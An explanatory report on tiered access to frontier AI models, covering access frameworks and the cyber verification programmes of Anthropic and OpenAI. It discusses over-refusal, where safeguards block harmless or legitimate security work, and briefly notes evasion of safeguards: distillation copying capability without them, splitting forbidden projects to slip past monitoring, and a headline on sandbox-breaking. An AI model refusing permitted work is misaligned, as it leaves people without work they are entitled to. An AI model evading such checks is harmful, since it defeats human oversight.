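# Tiered access to capable AI models and their evaluation results

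## What is tiered access, and what can be given or withheld?

Tiered access means giving different classes of user different levels of access to an AI model, to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or to the results of tests on it. For example, on 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, must apply and pass a verification process. Mythos customers are permitted to do more with the model at the same price as Fable customers, $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short chunk of text) and $40 per million output tokens.

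The split exists because many of the model's skills are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. For example, finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards either fixing it or breaking in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

Safeguards are measures that block dangerous requests. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, run classifiers, and monitor accounts for patterns that only show up over many requests. Classifiers are separate AI systems that check the traffic and stop the main model from answering when a request looks dangerous. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking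 behavior* (2026).

All of this relies mainly on the text of the exchange, which seldom shows whether the user has been hired to test a network or wants to steal from it. A developer that blocks every doubtful request will therefore block honest users too. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its cautiously tuned safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who never ask about security, so a professional tester would presumably be blocked far more often. Checking who the user is gives the developer information that the prompt lacks.

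### Who, what, on which conditions, and when

Every tiered access scheme has to settle who gets access, to what, under which conditions and when. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides the problem along similar lines. Its "access groups" run from a company's own staff through governments, auditors and research communities to the general public. Each group's access combines a component of the model, such as its outputs, code or weights, with a permission attached to that component, such as sampling from it, inspecting it or modifying it. A developer can grant these permissions separately, for example by letting somebody retrain a model without letting them look inside it.

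A developer can also offer a product that uses a model for one task, without giving direct access to the model. For example, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities, even if they have not passed the verification for cybersecurity work.

Conditions are the rules that come with access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points, may use Anthropic's programme only against systems they are authorised to assess. Other conditions concern data. As of November 2026, Anthropic keeps customers' traffic on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for 30 days for safety monitoring, unless the customer qualifies for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts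 or outputs.

Timing matters because a defender who gets the model a month before attackers can patch first. When a developer designs its tiers to give defenders or other beneficial users this kind of advantage, the practice is usually called differential access.

It helps to check any announcement against all four questions, because many cover only one or two. From the phrase "available to trusted partners", a reader learns who has access to a model, but not whether those partners have the weights on their own machines or log in to someone else's.

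### What a developer can grant

The least revealing form of access gives users only the model's outputs, with full safeguards in place. The user sends a prompt to a model running on servers that the developer controls, and receives an answer unless a safeguard blocks it. The developer can withdraw this access at any time. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, within days of launching them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. But revocation is weakened because users keep the answers they have already received. Anyone who collects enough answers can train another model on them, which is called distillation, and so copy some of the capability without the safeguards. Anthropic claims that illicit distillation of its models now happens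 at industrial scale.

The next kind of access is reduced refusals, where the user gets the same model through the same interface but with fewer blocks on dual-use requests. Anthropic measured the effect on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of cyber operations that take several stages to plan and carry out. Under each setting, the model attempted ten challenges five times each. The ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the settings for defensive work, 46 attempts were blocked at some point and four succeeded. Under the settings for authorised attack testing, none were blocked and 34 succeeded. These results are weak evidence of exact rates, because there were only ten challenges and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the weights were the same under all three settings, and completed attempts rose from zero to 34, so the setting matters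 a great deal to users in this field. Even the settings for attack testing block some requests, such as deploying ransomware. The developer can switch an account back to the stricter setting, but it cannot recall a working exploit that the user has already saved.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the access holder chooses, which changes how it behaves. Kembery and colleagues mention groups who fine-tune models to work better in languages with little training data. But further training can also undo a model's refusals or teach it something its developer deliberately left out. If the developer runs the training on its own servers and the access holder only supplies the examples, the developer can screen the examples beforehand and delete the altered model afterwards, so it can largely revoke this kind of access.

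A developer can also give outsiders access to the model's internal activity, the values that the network computes between prompt and answer. Researchers use these values to investigate why a model behaves as it does and whether it represents something internally that its answers leave out. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, while white-box access adds the internal activity and the weights. In intermediate arrangements, an outsider runs tests on the internals of a model that stays on the developer's machines. The developer can later withdraw this access but can't take back what the outsider has learned. Kembery and colleagues point out that users may also be able to extract information about one component through their access to another.

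Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own hardware, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass copies on. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and releasing one cannot be undone. A contract can require a single recipient to delete its copy, but the developer then depends on that recipient's honesty and security.

Test results don't fit neatly on this scale, because a person can have them without any access to the model. The results that matter most here come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of one such test, in which models tried to turn vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had since patched, into working exploits.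 Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, the next model, produced working exploits 181 times.

Evaluators often run such tests on a version with the safeguards relaxed or removed, to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers then publish a selection of the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it falls short of replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic holds the second conclusion "with some uncertainty", and it ran most of the evaluations itself.

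Judgements like these help decide which safeguards a model needs, so it matters how firm they are. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the 5.2 model stays below the same threshold, but seems right to complain that the company has not made clear what score would have crossed it.

The uses of test results depend on how detailed they are. A headline score helps a government or hospital judge how urgently to prepare. A full transcript of a successful attack could also serve as instructions for repeating it. Neither can be taken back once it has circulated.

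### From GPT-2 to identity checks

The argument about withholding models began in earnest in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 but published only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full weights in November. A few outside research groups got the larger versions early to study them.

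When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private. Approved users could reach the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it prompts. Developers also needed approval for the applications they built on it. OpenAI restricted access partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that an openly published GPT-3 would help people produce disinformation in bulk.

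*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this arrangement into a general idea. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled interaction instead of giving them a copy to use as they please. Shevlane starts from the observation that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does work. Sharing the file gives people both, but a developer who keeps it on a server can let them use the tool without being able to inspect or copy the file.

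Shevlane thought that developers could never limit a dual-use technology to good uses by choosing which information to publish, because any know-how that enables good uses also enables bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers were often offensive. The researchers published the model but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text. This stopped users who could not replace the code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of the model. A developer who may have misjudged the risk also cannot recall published information or stop recipients from passing it on.

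Shevlane also distinguished two kinds of control, both still in use. Use controls govern who may do what with the system. Some are built into the software, such as trained refusals. Others are part of the procedure for getting an account, such as vetting applicants and turning away those with a forbidden purpose. Today's verification programmes are procedural use controls. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round the use controls by altering the model or building another like it. Distillation undermines these controls and is probably the weakest point in his account, because it lets a user reproduce part of the model without ever seeing the model file.

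*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. These levels made it easier to describe what a company had done. Kembery and colleagues call such spectrum models helpful but warn that they can suggest that uses and risks grow in step with openness, which is not necessarily true. The gradient also describes only how far a developer has opened a system, so it puts Fable and Mythos, both available through an API, at the same level even though they differ in who is allowed to use them.

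For some years, most users' access depended on price. A more expensive subscription bought higher usage limits and earlier use of the strongest models, and anyone with a credit card qualified. Identity began to matter in 2025, when OpenAI started requiring a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted to use some models in its API. The larger change came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the partners of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software whose members included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Willison judged the caution warranted, though he remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He was persuaded partly because maintainers of Linux and other open-source projects said they were already receiving a flood of good AI-written bug reports.

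By October 2026 Anthropic was sorting applicants into three levels according to the security work they do. Access still partly depends on payment, since only customers who buy the Enterprise plan can use Mythos through Claude Security.

### Tiered access and staged release

A staged release makes everyone wait for the same thing. GPT-2 is the standard example, since after nine months a student and a security agency could download identical files. Tiered access gives different users different access, and this difference is meant to last as long as the risk does.

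Staged release and tiered access are easy to confuse in their first weeks, when both look like a short list of favoured customers. In late June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. It called the limit temporary and promised "broader availability in the coming weeks", which makes this a staged release. Anthropic, by contrast, said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to all its users once it had better safeguards. A general release followed in June with Fable 5, but access remained tiered, because the public received the model with the safeguards on and the Glasswing partners received it with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

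Staged releases and lasting tiers need different justifications. A developer that stages a release has to show that the delay has a benefit, such as time to patch. Under lasting tiers, excluded users may never get the same access, so the developer must explain to them how it decided who qualifies and how they can qualify later.

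## On what principles should a developer decide who gets what?

Proposals for choosing between applicants differ mainly in whether they start from a grid of user groups and permissions, the defenders a developer wants to strengthen, or the properties of the system it is about to release. The starting point matters because a developer easily overlooks applicants who fit none of its categories.

### A grid of users and permissions

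Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, complained that AI companies made access decisions ad hoc, with little explanation or evidence. They wanted each company to publish a procedure, called a Responsible Access Policy, and to lay out the results in an Access Assessment Matrix. The rows of their example matrix are user groups: governments and AI safety institutes (state bodies that test models), trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. The columns are ways of using the model: a chat window, an API for sampling outputs, an API for fine-tuning, and a download of the weights. In each cell, the developer records whether there is strong evidence that this access would be safe and highly beneficial, the question needs more research, or the risks seem likely to outweigh the benefits.

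To fill in a cell, the developer needs to know what skill, time and money the group has, and what the model can do through that kind of access, since fine-tuning may bring out abilities that a chat window does not. If the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest letting the group use the model for a sustained period through a closely monitored API. They also want the developer to decide in advance how strong the evidence must be, who is accountable for the decision and what would change it. They see harm in excessive caution too, because it can delay safety research, keep the public from finding useful applications and leave decisions about AI to fewer people.

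The matrix makes a decision easy to inspect, but it doesn't specify how to weigh benefits against risks, so two developers with the same evidence could fill it in differently. The example version is also out of date. Like Solaiman's gradient of release, it can't show the difference between Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. It also has no row for defenders, such as a hospital that wants to test its own network, which is neither auditing the model nor doing research on it. A developer could easily add a column for reduced refusals and a row for defenders, but it would then need a way to rank the defenders.

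### Starting from the defenders

Differential access can supply that ranking, at least in cybersecurity. The developer first measures the model's offensive skill, for example on a scale from no skill to that of a well-funded state, and uses the highest score in any branch of the work. It then picks a goal, such as reducing the number of flaws in widely used open-source software. Finally, it rates possible users on criticality, which is how much harm a successful attack on them would cause, and maturity, which is how well they can secure and use a powerful tool.

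A developer whose model carries little risk should promote access, which can mean publishing the model, giving defenders early use of it or helping them pay for it. Promotion also makes sense when freely available models are already as good. As the risk grows, the developer should manage access by giving verified users more dual-use capabilities than the public gets, in exchange for closer monitoring. It should deny access by default only in extreme cases, such as a model that would give a criminal gang the abilities of a state. Even then it should help defenders, for example by admitting a handful of them, or by using the model itself to attack their systems with permission and sharing the findings.

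A developer that manages access must review applicants, and it needs rules about both their purposes and the applicants themselves. Applicants declare what they intend to do, and the developer later compares their traffic with the declaration. To assess identity and trustworthiness, developers can borrow from banks, which must check who their customers are and examine the riskier ones more closely. The developer can then give approved applicants a separate version of the model. Alternatively, it can offer everyone the same model and check permission only when a request involves a dual-use skill, so that far fewer people have to identify themselves.

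### Starting from the system

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, classify the system before considering who wants access. Tier 1 is for learning. Its systems are deliberately limited, and anyone may use them anonymously or download the weights. Tier 2 is for research, development and business, and requires registration, identity checks and usage terms that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers systems at or near the frontier. Vetted organisations use these through a hosted service or a structured agreement, the operator logs what they do, and nobody publishes the weights.

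Toh and Jain assign a system to the highest tier that any of four axes indicates:

- Capability, which they would judge at the border between Tiers 2 and 3 mainly by dangerous-capability evaluations.
- Autonomy, on five levels that run from answering prompts to acquiring resources or modifying its own deployment.
- The domain, because the same mistake costs more in a power grid than in a classroom.
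- Usage and safety, meaning the purpose for which the developer offers the system and the evidence that its safeguards hold.

Assigning a model to the highest applicable tier prevents a developer from placing a frontier model in Tier 1 by calling it educational. Evidence of safety then affects how generous access can be within that tier.

They also state the idea mathematically. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). The permitted breadth B is the largest X that keeps the expected risk R within a limit set by a regulator:

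B(C, A, D, S) = max { X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max }

Here C is capability, A is autonomy, D is the stakes in the domain, and S is the indicator of usage and safety. K is the strength of the controls the operator still has, such as identity checks, logging and revocation. K falls as access, X, widens. A more capable system therefore needs narrower access to keep the risk under the same limit. Toh and Jain think nobody should build or deploy a system above a maximum capability.

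Nobody has measured these functions, so the formula states a principle but can't yet be used to calculate anything. It also has no terms for benefits, for what attackers can already do without the system, or for the user. A regulator can use it to judge roughly how widely to share a system, but not whether to choose the hospital or the software company. For that choice, Toh and Jain rely on vetting, legitimate need and organisational responsibility.

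Toh and Jain want independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, to define and assign the tiers, because no one independently verifies how developers classify their own systems. They concede that the science of evaluation is young and that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands. They also expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish theirs anyway.

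### Shared principles and their conflicts

Three principles recur in all these proposals. Least privilege, a rule from computer security, means giving each user only the access that a task requires, and only for as long as it lasts. An auditor who needs to fine-tune a model, for example, does not automatically get the weights. Proportionality means that conditions become stricter as the model becomes more capable. Revocability means preferring access that the developer can take back. Kembery and Reed want developers to be especially cautious before granting anything irreversible, and Toh and Jain argue against open frontier weights mainly on the grounds that developers lose control after release.

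Marginal risk is the risk that access adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The proposals differ more in how much they rely on this principle. It is central to differential access, which favours promoting access once open models have similar capabilities. Kembery and Reed treat it as one of the things decision-makers know least about. Toh and Jain's formula limits total risk without accounting for what is already available.

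If a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model, proportionality still calls for strict tiers, because the developer's own model is as capable as before. But the marginal risk of sharing it has dropped, and the restrictions now mostly inconvenience honest users. If every developer measures its model against whatever its competitors have released, each release gives developers an excuse for the next.

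A developer can prevent this drift by fixing the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does so in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The test is whether a model can replace rare experts whom a team would otherwise need, and a footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. But a fixed baseline describes the real world less accurately every year. It would make sense to use a fixed baseline to judge how dangerous a model is, and a current one to judge whether restricting it would still achieve anything.

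Proportionality also conflicts with defenders' need for the strongest model. Defenders have to find a flaw before an attacker does, and a weaker model finds fewer flaws. A restriction doesn't affect a state that has built or stolen its own model, so it can leave defenders less well equipped than their attackers. The developer can reduce the conflict by giving the full model to fewer recipients under stricter conditions. But if stronger models require more mature users, the organisations with the weakest defences are the first to lose access. The usual remedy is to give the model to security companies that protect many such organisations.

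Least privilege works best when applicants can describe their task in advance. Someone looking for unknown flaws can't list them in an application, and narrow permissions may exclude the software that contains them. OpenAI leans towards broad access in its cybersecurity action plan, which it organises around "democratizing access" to defensive tools for trusted actors across society. OpenAI still decides whom to trust, but it treats having too few defenders with access as a problem in itself.

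Revocable access also harms honest users, because nobody can safely depend on a tool that may be withdrawn without warning. When Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, customers in good standing lost access along with everyone else. Kembery and Reed suggest that developers look for ways to ease the burden on users who lose access. A notice period for ordinary changes would help, provided the developer can still cut off abusive accounts immediately.

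### Three people ask for the same thing

Suppose a hospital's security team, a lone bug hunter and an anonymous user have each found a possible software flaw and ask a model to help prove that it can be exploited. Such a proof can help a defender decide which of a hundred reported flaws to fix first, but an attacker can use it to break in. Assume the model matches a human expert at this work and the developer has decided to manage access.

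If the developer starts from the defenders, the anonymous user gets an explanation of the flaw and advice on fixing it, but no working proof. The bug hunter can show a record of reporting flaws responsibly, so once the developer has checked their identity, the model will help with the proof, though not with planning an attack on a particular target, and the developer logs the work. The hospital is far more critical than the bug hunter but probably less mature. It may have no one to supervise the tool, and a stolen hospital password would give a criminal the same access. So the developer would probably help it through a security company or a finished product that scans its systems. If the next model is much more dangerous, independent bug hunters are likely to lose access early, because they are numerous and hard to oversee.

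Under MAIAM, the developer or regulator first classifies the model, and an expert-level frontier system with these skills would probably be in Tier 3. The anonymous user then cannot use it, even for harmless questions, and has to use a less capable system. The hospital can apply as an organisation with a legitimate need and somebody to hold responsible. The bug hunter's position is less clear, because Toh and Jain say Tier 3 is for vetted organisations and purposes but also want it open to vetted researchers. A person without an institution might get in, or might have to use a weaker Tier 2 model.

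The bug hunter probably gets more direct access than the hospital under differential access and less under MAIAM, because the schemes use different standards of trustworthiness. Differential access favors users who can handle the tool safely, while MAIAM favors users with an institution that can answer for the tool's use. If a developer promises access to "trusted" users without saying which standard it uses, neither applicant learns much about what access to expect.

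### What the companies have committed to

The large developers publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will respond as their models become more dangerous. Toh and Jain observe that these frameworks cover what the developer must do but contain little about who may have the resulting capability. This is largely true of the current versions from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts access controls among the measures that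 Anthropic promises to keep regardless of what its competitors do. Access controls are therefore a firmer commitment than the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

Even so, the commitment leaves most of the decision to Anthropic. In it, Anthropic promises to attach controls to exemptions, but does not define a trusted user and says that "specifics may change" so long as the measures stay at least as robust. The commitment concerns chemical and biological weapons, whereas the three levels into which Anthropic was sorting applicants by October 2026 concern cybersecurity. Anthropic says it will publish changes in its Risk Reports and aims to have outsiders review those reports, which gives readers some way to check. They will need to check often, since Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July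 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April. OpenAI (2026) said this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published a separate framework in May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. Kembery and Reed had criticised the original Preparedness Framework for proposing to restrict dangerous models to trusted parties without giving criteria for who counts as trusted. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the second version, objects that it "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to models at Critical, its highest capability level.

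That omission became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

Both companies publish their access programmes separately from their frameworks. OpenAI, for instance, announced its pilot for defenders in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Separate publication lets a company adjust eligibility quickly when it discovers a mistake. The company may also be able to change who qualifies without amending its safety framework, so an applicant learns more from the programme's current terms than from the framework. Kembery and Reed propose that the eligibility criteria and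 the conditions for withdrawing access be set out in advance, which would address much of this problem.

### Do tiers restrict people when the hazard lies in uses?

The main objection to all these schemes is that they sort people by identity, although the harm comes from how people use the models. A verified tester can turn criminal or lose a password, and many anonymous users who ask about a flaw mean no harm. On this view, a developer should ignore identity and block dangerous uses for everyone.

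The objection is right for some requests. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to deploy ransomware, so a developer can refuse everyone, as Anthropic does. It can also safely advise anyone on installing a security update. But the hospital and a thief may ask for the same proof in the same words, so a developer that ignores who is asking has to help both or refuse both. A person's identity is imperfect evidence of what they intend, but it gives investigators someone to question if something goes wrong.

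A careful scheme monitors use as well as checking identity. Because users have declared a purpose, the developer can notice when their requests depart from it. It also has to review each account over time, since a user can split a forbidden project into requests that each look innocent. Bank customers have similarly split large payments to stay below a reporting limit, and US law now treats the splitting itself as an offence. A developer can likewise withdraw users' access for trying to evade its monitoring.

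The objection is much stronger against tiers that cover more than the ambiguous requests. Under MAIAM, a person who won't identify themselves cannot use a Tier 3 system even to translate a letter. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is narrower, since it mainly affects requests about cybersecurity and biology. Checking permission only when somebody makes a dual-use request would be narrower still. This seems the best rule where the developer can make it work, because people would have to prove who they are only for requests whose purpose is unclear from the text. Its success depends on how reliably the developer can recognise those requests and vet the people who make them, and it can still shut out an honest bug hunter who has no credentials.

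## How do the access programmes for cybersecurity work?

OpenAI and Anthropic run the two most developed access programmes for cybersecurity. In both, applicants prove who they are and describe their security work, and the company lifts some of the blocks it places on ordinary users. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels for approved users, called Blue and Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. A red team is a group that tests its own organisation's systems, or a client's, by attacking them.

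### From invitations to applications

Anthropic initially chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got the model, but Anthropic did not name them in the announcement.

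Members could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to run penetration tests. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times what Mythos 5.2 cost in November. In return, Anthropic expected partners to share what they learned with each other where they could. It also promised a public report within 90 days.

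A few dozen members can protect many people if their software runs on most of the world's computers. But Anthropic published no criteria for joining, and organisations spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200, but declined to name the new ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

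The new members worked in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. It also quotes Justin Beals, who runs the security company Strike Graph. He supported a controlled release but warned that organisations with access become valuable targets, and said Anthropic should keep checking them after admitting them. Anthropic's later account security rules partly address this concern.

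OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot in February, and by June it was vetting individual researchers as well as organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced Blue and Red on 10 August, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained specifically for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) explains that many defenders had faced high refusal rates on the leading models. A stronger specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November.

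On 6 October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing and an older verification programme with the Cyber Verification Program, which has a single application process. The older verification programme was free to join and offered one level of reduced safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the new programme's least restricted tier, and did not need new approval for the models they already used.

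### Fable and Mythos

The safeguards that separate Claude Fable 5.2 from Claude Mythos 5.2 make little difference outside the restricted fields. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports only the Mythos score, 76.3% on the company's test of multistage operations.

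Since October, a customer's tier has mattered at least as much as which model they use. The verification programme adjusts the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, so a customer with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 and still be blocked from developing an exploit. Another customer may use Opus 5.5 with almost no blocks.

When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of multistage operations under the settings for each tier, the model did about as well with the Red Team safeguards as with none, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic therefore has to rely on vetting, monitoring and account security to stop a dishonest member. The Defense settings stopped most attempts, but that tier isn't designed for multistage operations, so the result doesn't show how often Anthropic's safeguards interrupt somebody who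 is analysing malware.

Claude Security customers can't give Mythos instructions and receive only a list of flaws in their own code, with severity ratings and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because they can try to steer the model towards an attack. To work on a fix interactively, customers have to use whichever models they already have. Anthropic is helping security companies build similar tools, which could reach hospitals and utilities that would never apply for access themselves.

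### Joining Anthropic's programme

As of 2 December 2026, anyone with a paid Claude plan could apply for Defense Access, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). This tier is meant for work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, and is available only to organisations, for up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify for Specialized Access, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access.

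Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may ask them to take a live selfie. They also describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and one of their administrators applies for everyone.

The Red Team tier requires much more evidence. A company applying for its own red team must show that it has a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a bug bounty (paying outsiders to report flaws) that has run for at least a year. It must name the team and its leader, and show the team's skill through professional certifications, public work or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

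A testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

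These documents are good evidence that an applicant tests security for a living, but they provide little evidence about whether the applicant has permission for any particular future test. Anthropic relies on the team itself to confirm that permission.

Applicants must also attest that they protect their accounts. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor authentication, in which users need a second proof of identity besides a password. They must also replace API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December the second proof must resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection. Anthropic gives conflicting instructions about API keys, asking Red Team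 applicants to replace them weekly but also telling administrators to turn them off.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and on Red Team applications within two weeks, although high demand was slowing Red Team reviews in early December. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.

After an Enterprise or API account is approved, an administrator must assign the access tier to a particular role or workspace, a separate area within the account, before anyone can use it. Anthropic advises reserving Red Team Access for people who do offensive work and giving no tier to employees outside security. If a company using the API exceeds its user limit, every workspace loses access until the company is back within the limit. Assigning tiers this way follows the principle of least privilege, but the programme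 applies it only partly, since Team plans give Defense Access to every user.

Anthropic retains members' traffic and by default requires that people can review the warnings its automated systems raise. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. Anthropic has also promised a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data on infrastructure the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. It wasn't yet generally available in early December.

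A security firm needs further approval to use the programme for clients. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and the client sees only finished work, such as a report. Anthropic was also accepting applications for Defense Access products that clients can use but can't direct, provided data retention is on. It was not yet accepting applications for products that let clients prompt the model.

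### Joining Daybreak

OpenAI has separate application routes for individuals, companies and governments. As of 30 November 2026, it allowed individuals aged 18 or over to apply for Blue but reserved Red for organisations, apart from a few existing exceptions. Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for enterprises, asks for identification and details of the applicant's professional use. Applicants must also be willing to answer further questions before and after they get access. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. An honest applicant could presumably be refused under the last criterion because their work helps few other people. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee approval.

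OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about which documents an organisation needs, but its security rules for individuals are stricter. It requires individuals to have a paid plan, extra login protections called Advanced Account Security, and at least one physical security key, which is a small device that proves the user's identity with a secret code nobody can copy. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. The rule applied to new members first, and existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply.

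The two levels, Blue and Red, cover different models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Blue users have the same safeguards as the public on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red reduces refusals on those newer models as well, and gives organisations access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs separate approval and must register the internet addresses it will connect from.

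An employee with Blue access can get reduced refusals on the slightly older GPT-6 Astra if their employer has Red access, but an independent researcher with Blue access cannot. This rule was introduced in the second half of November. On 16 November, OpenAI still said on its help pages that Astra kept its standard safeguards under Blue and that the company was working to change this.

Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. They are right that independent researchers can't get reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest models. But nobody in that report compared those open models with GPT-6 Sol under reduced refusals, so it is unclear whether this restriction puts researchers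 behind attackers. Anthropic makes the opposite compromise, giving Defense members its newest model but blocking more of what they might do with it. A researcher who mainly needs to find subtle flaws may prefer Anthropic's approach, while one who keeps running into refusals may do better with an older model that refuses less.

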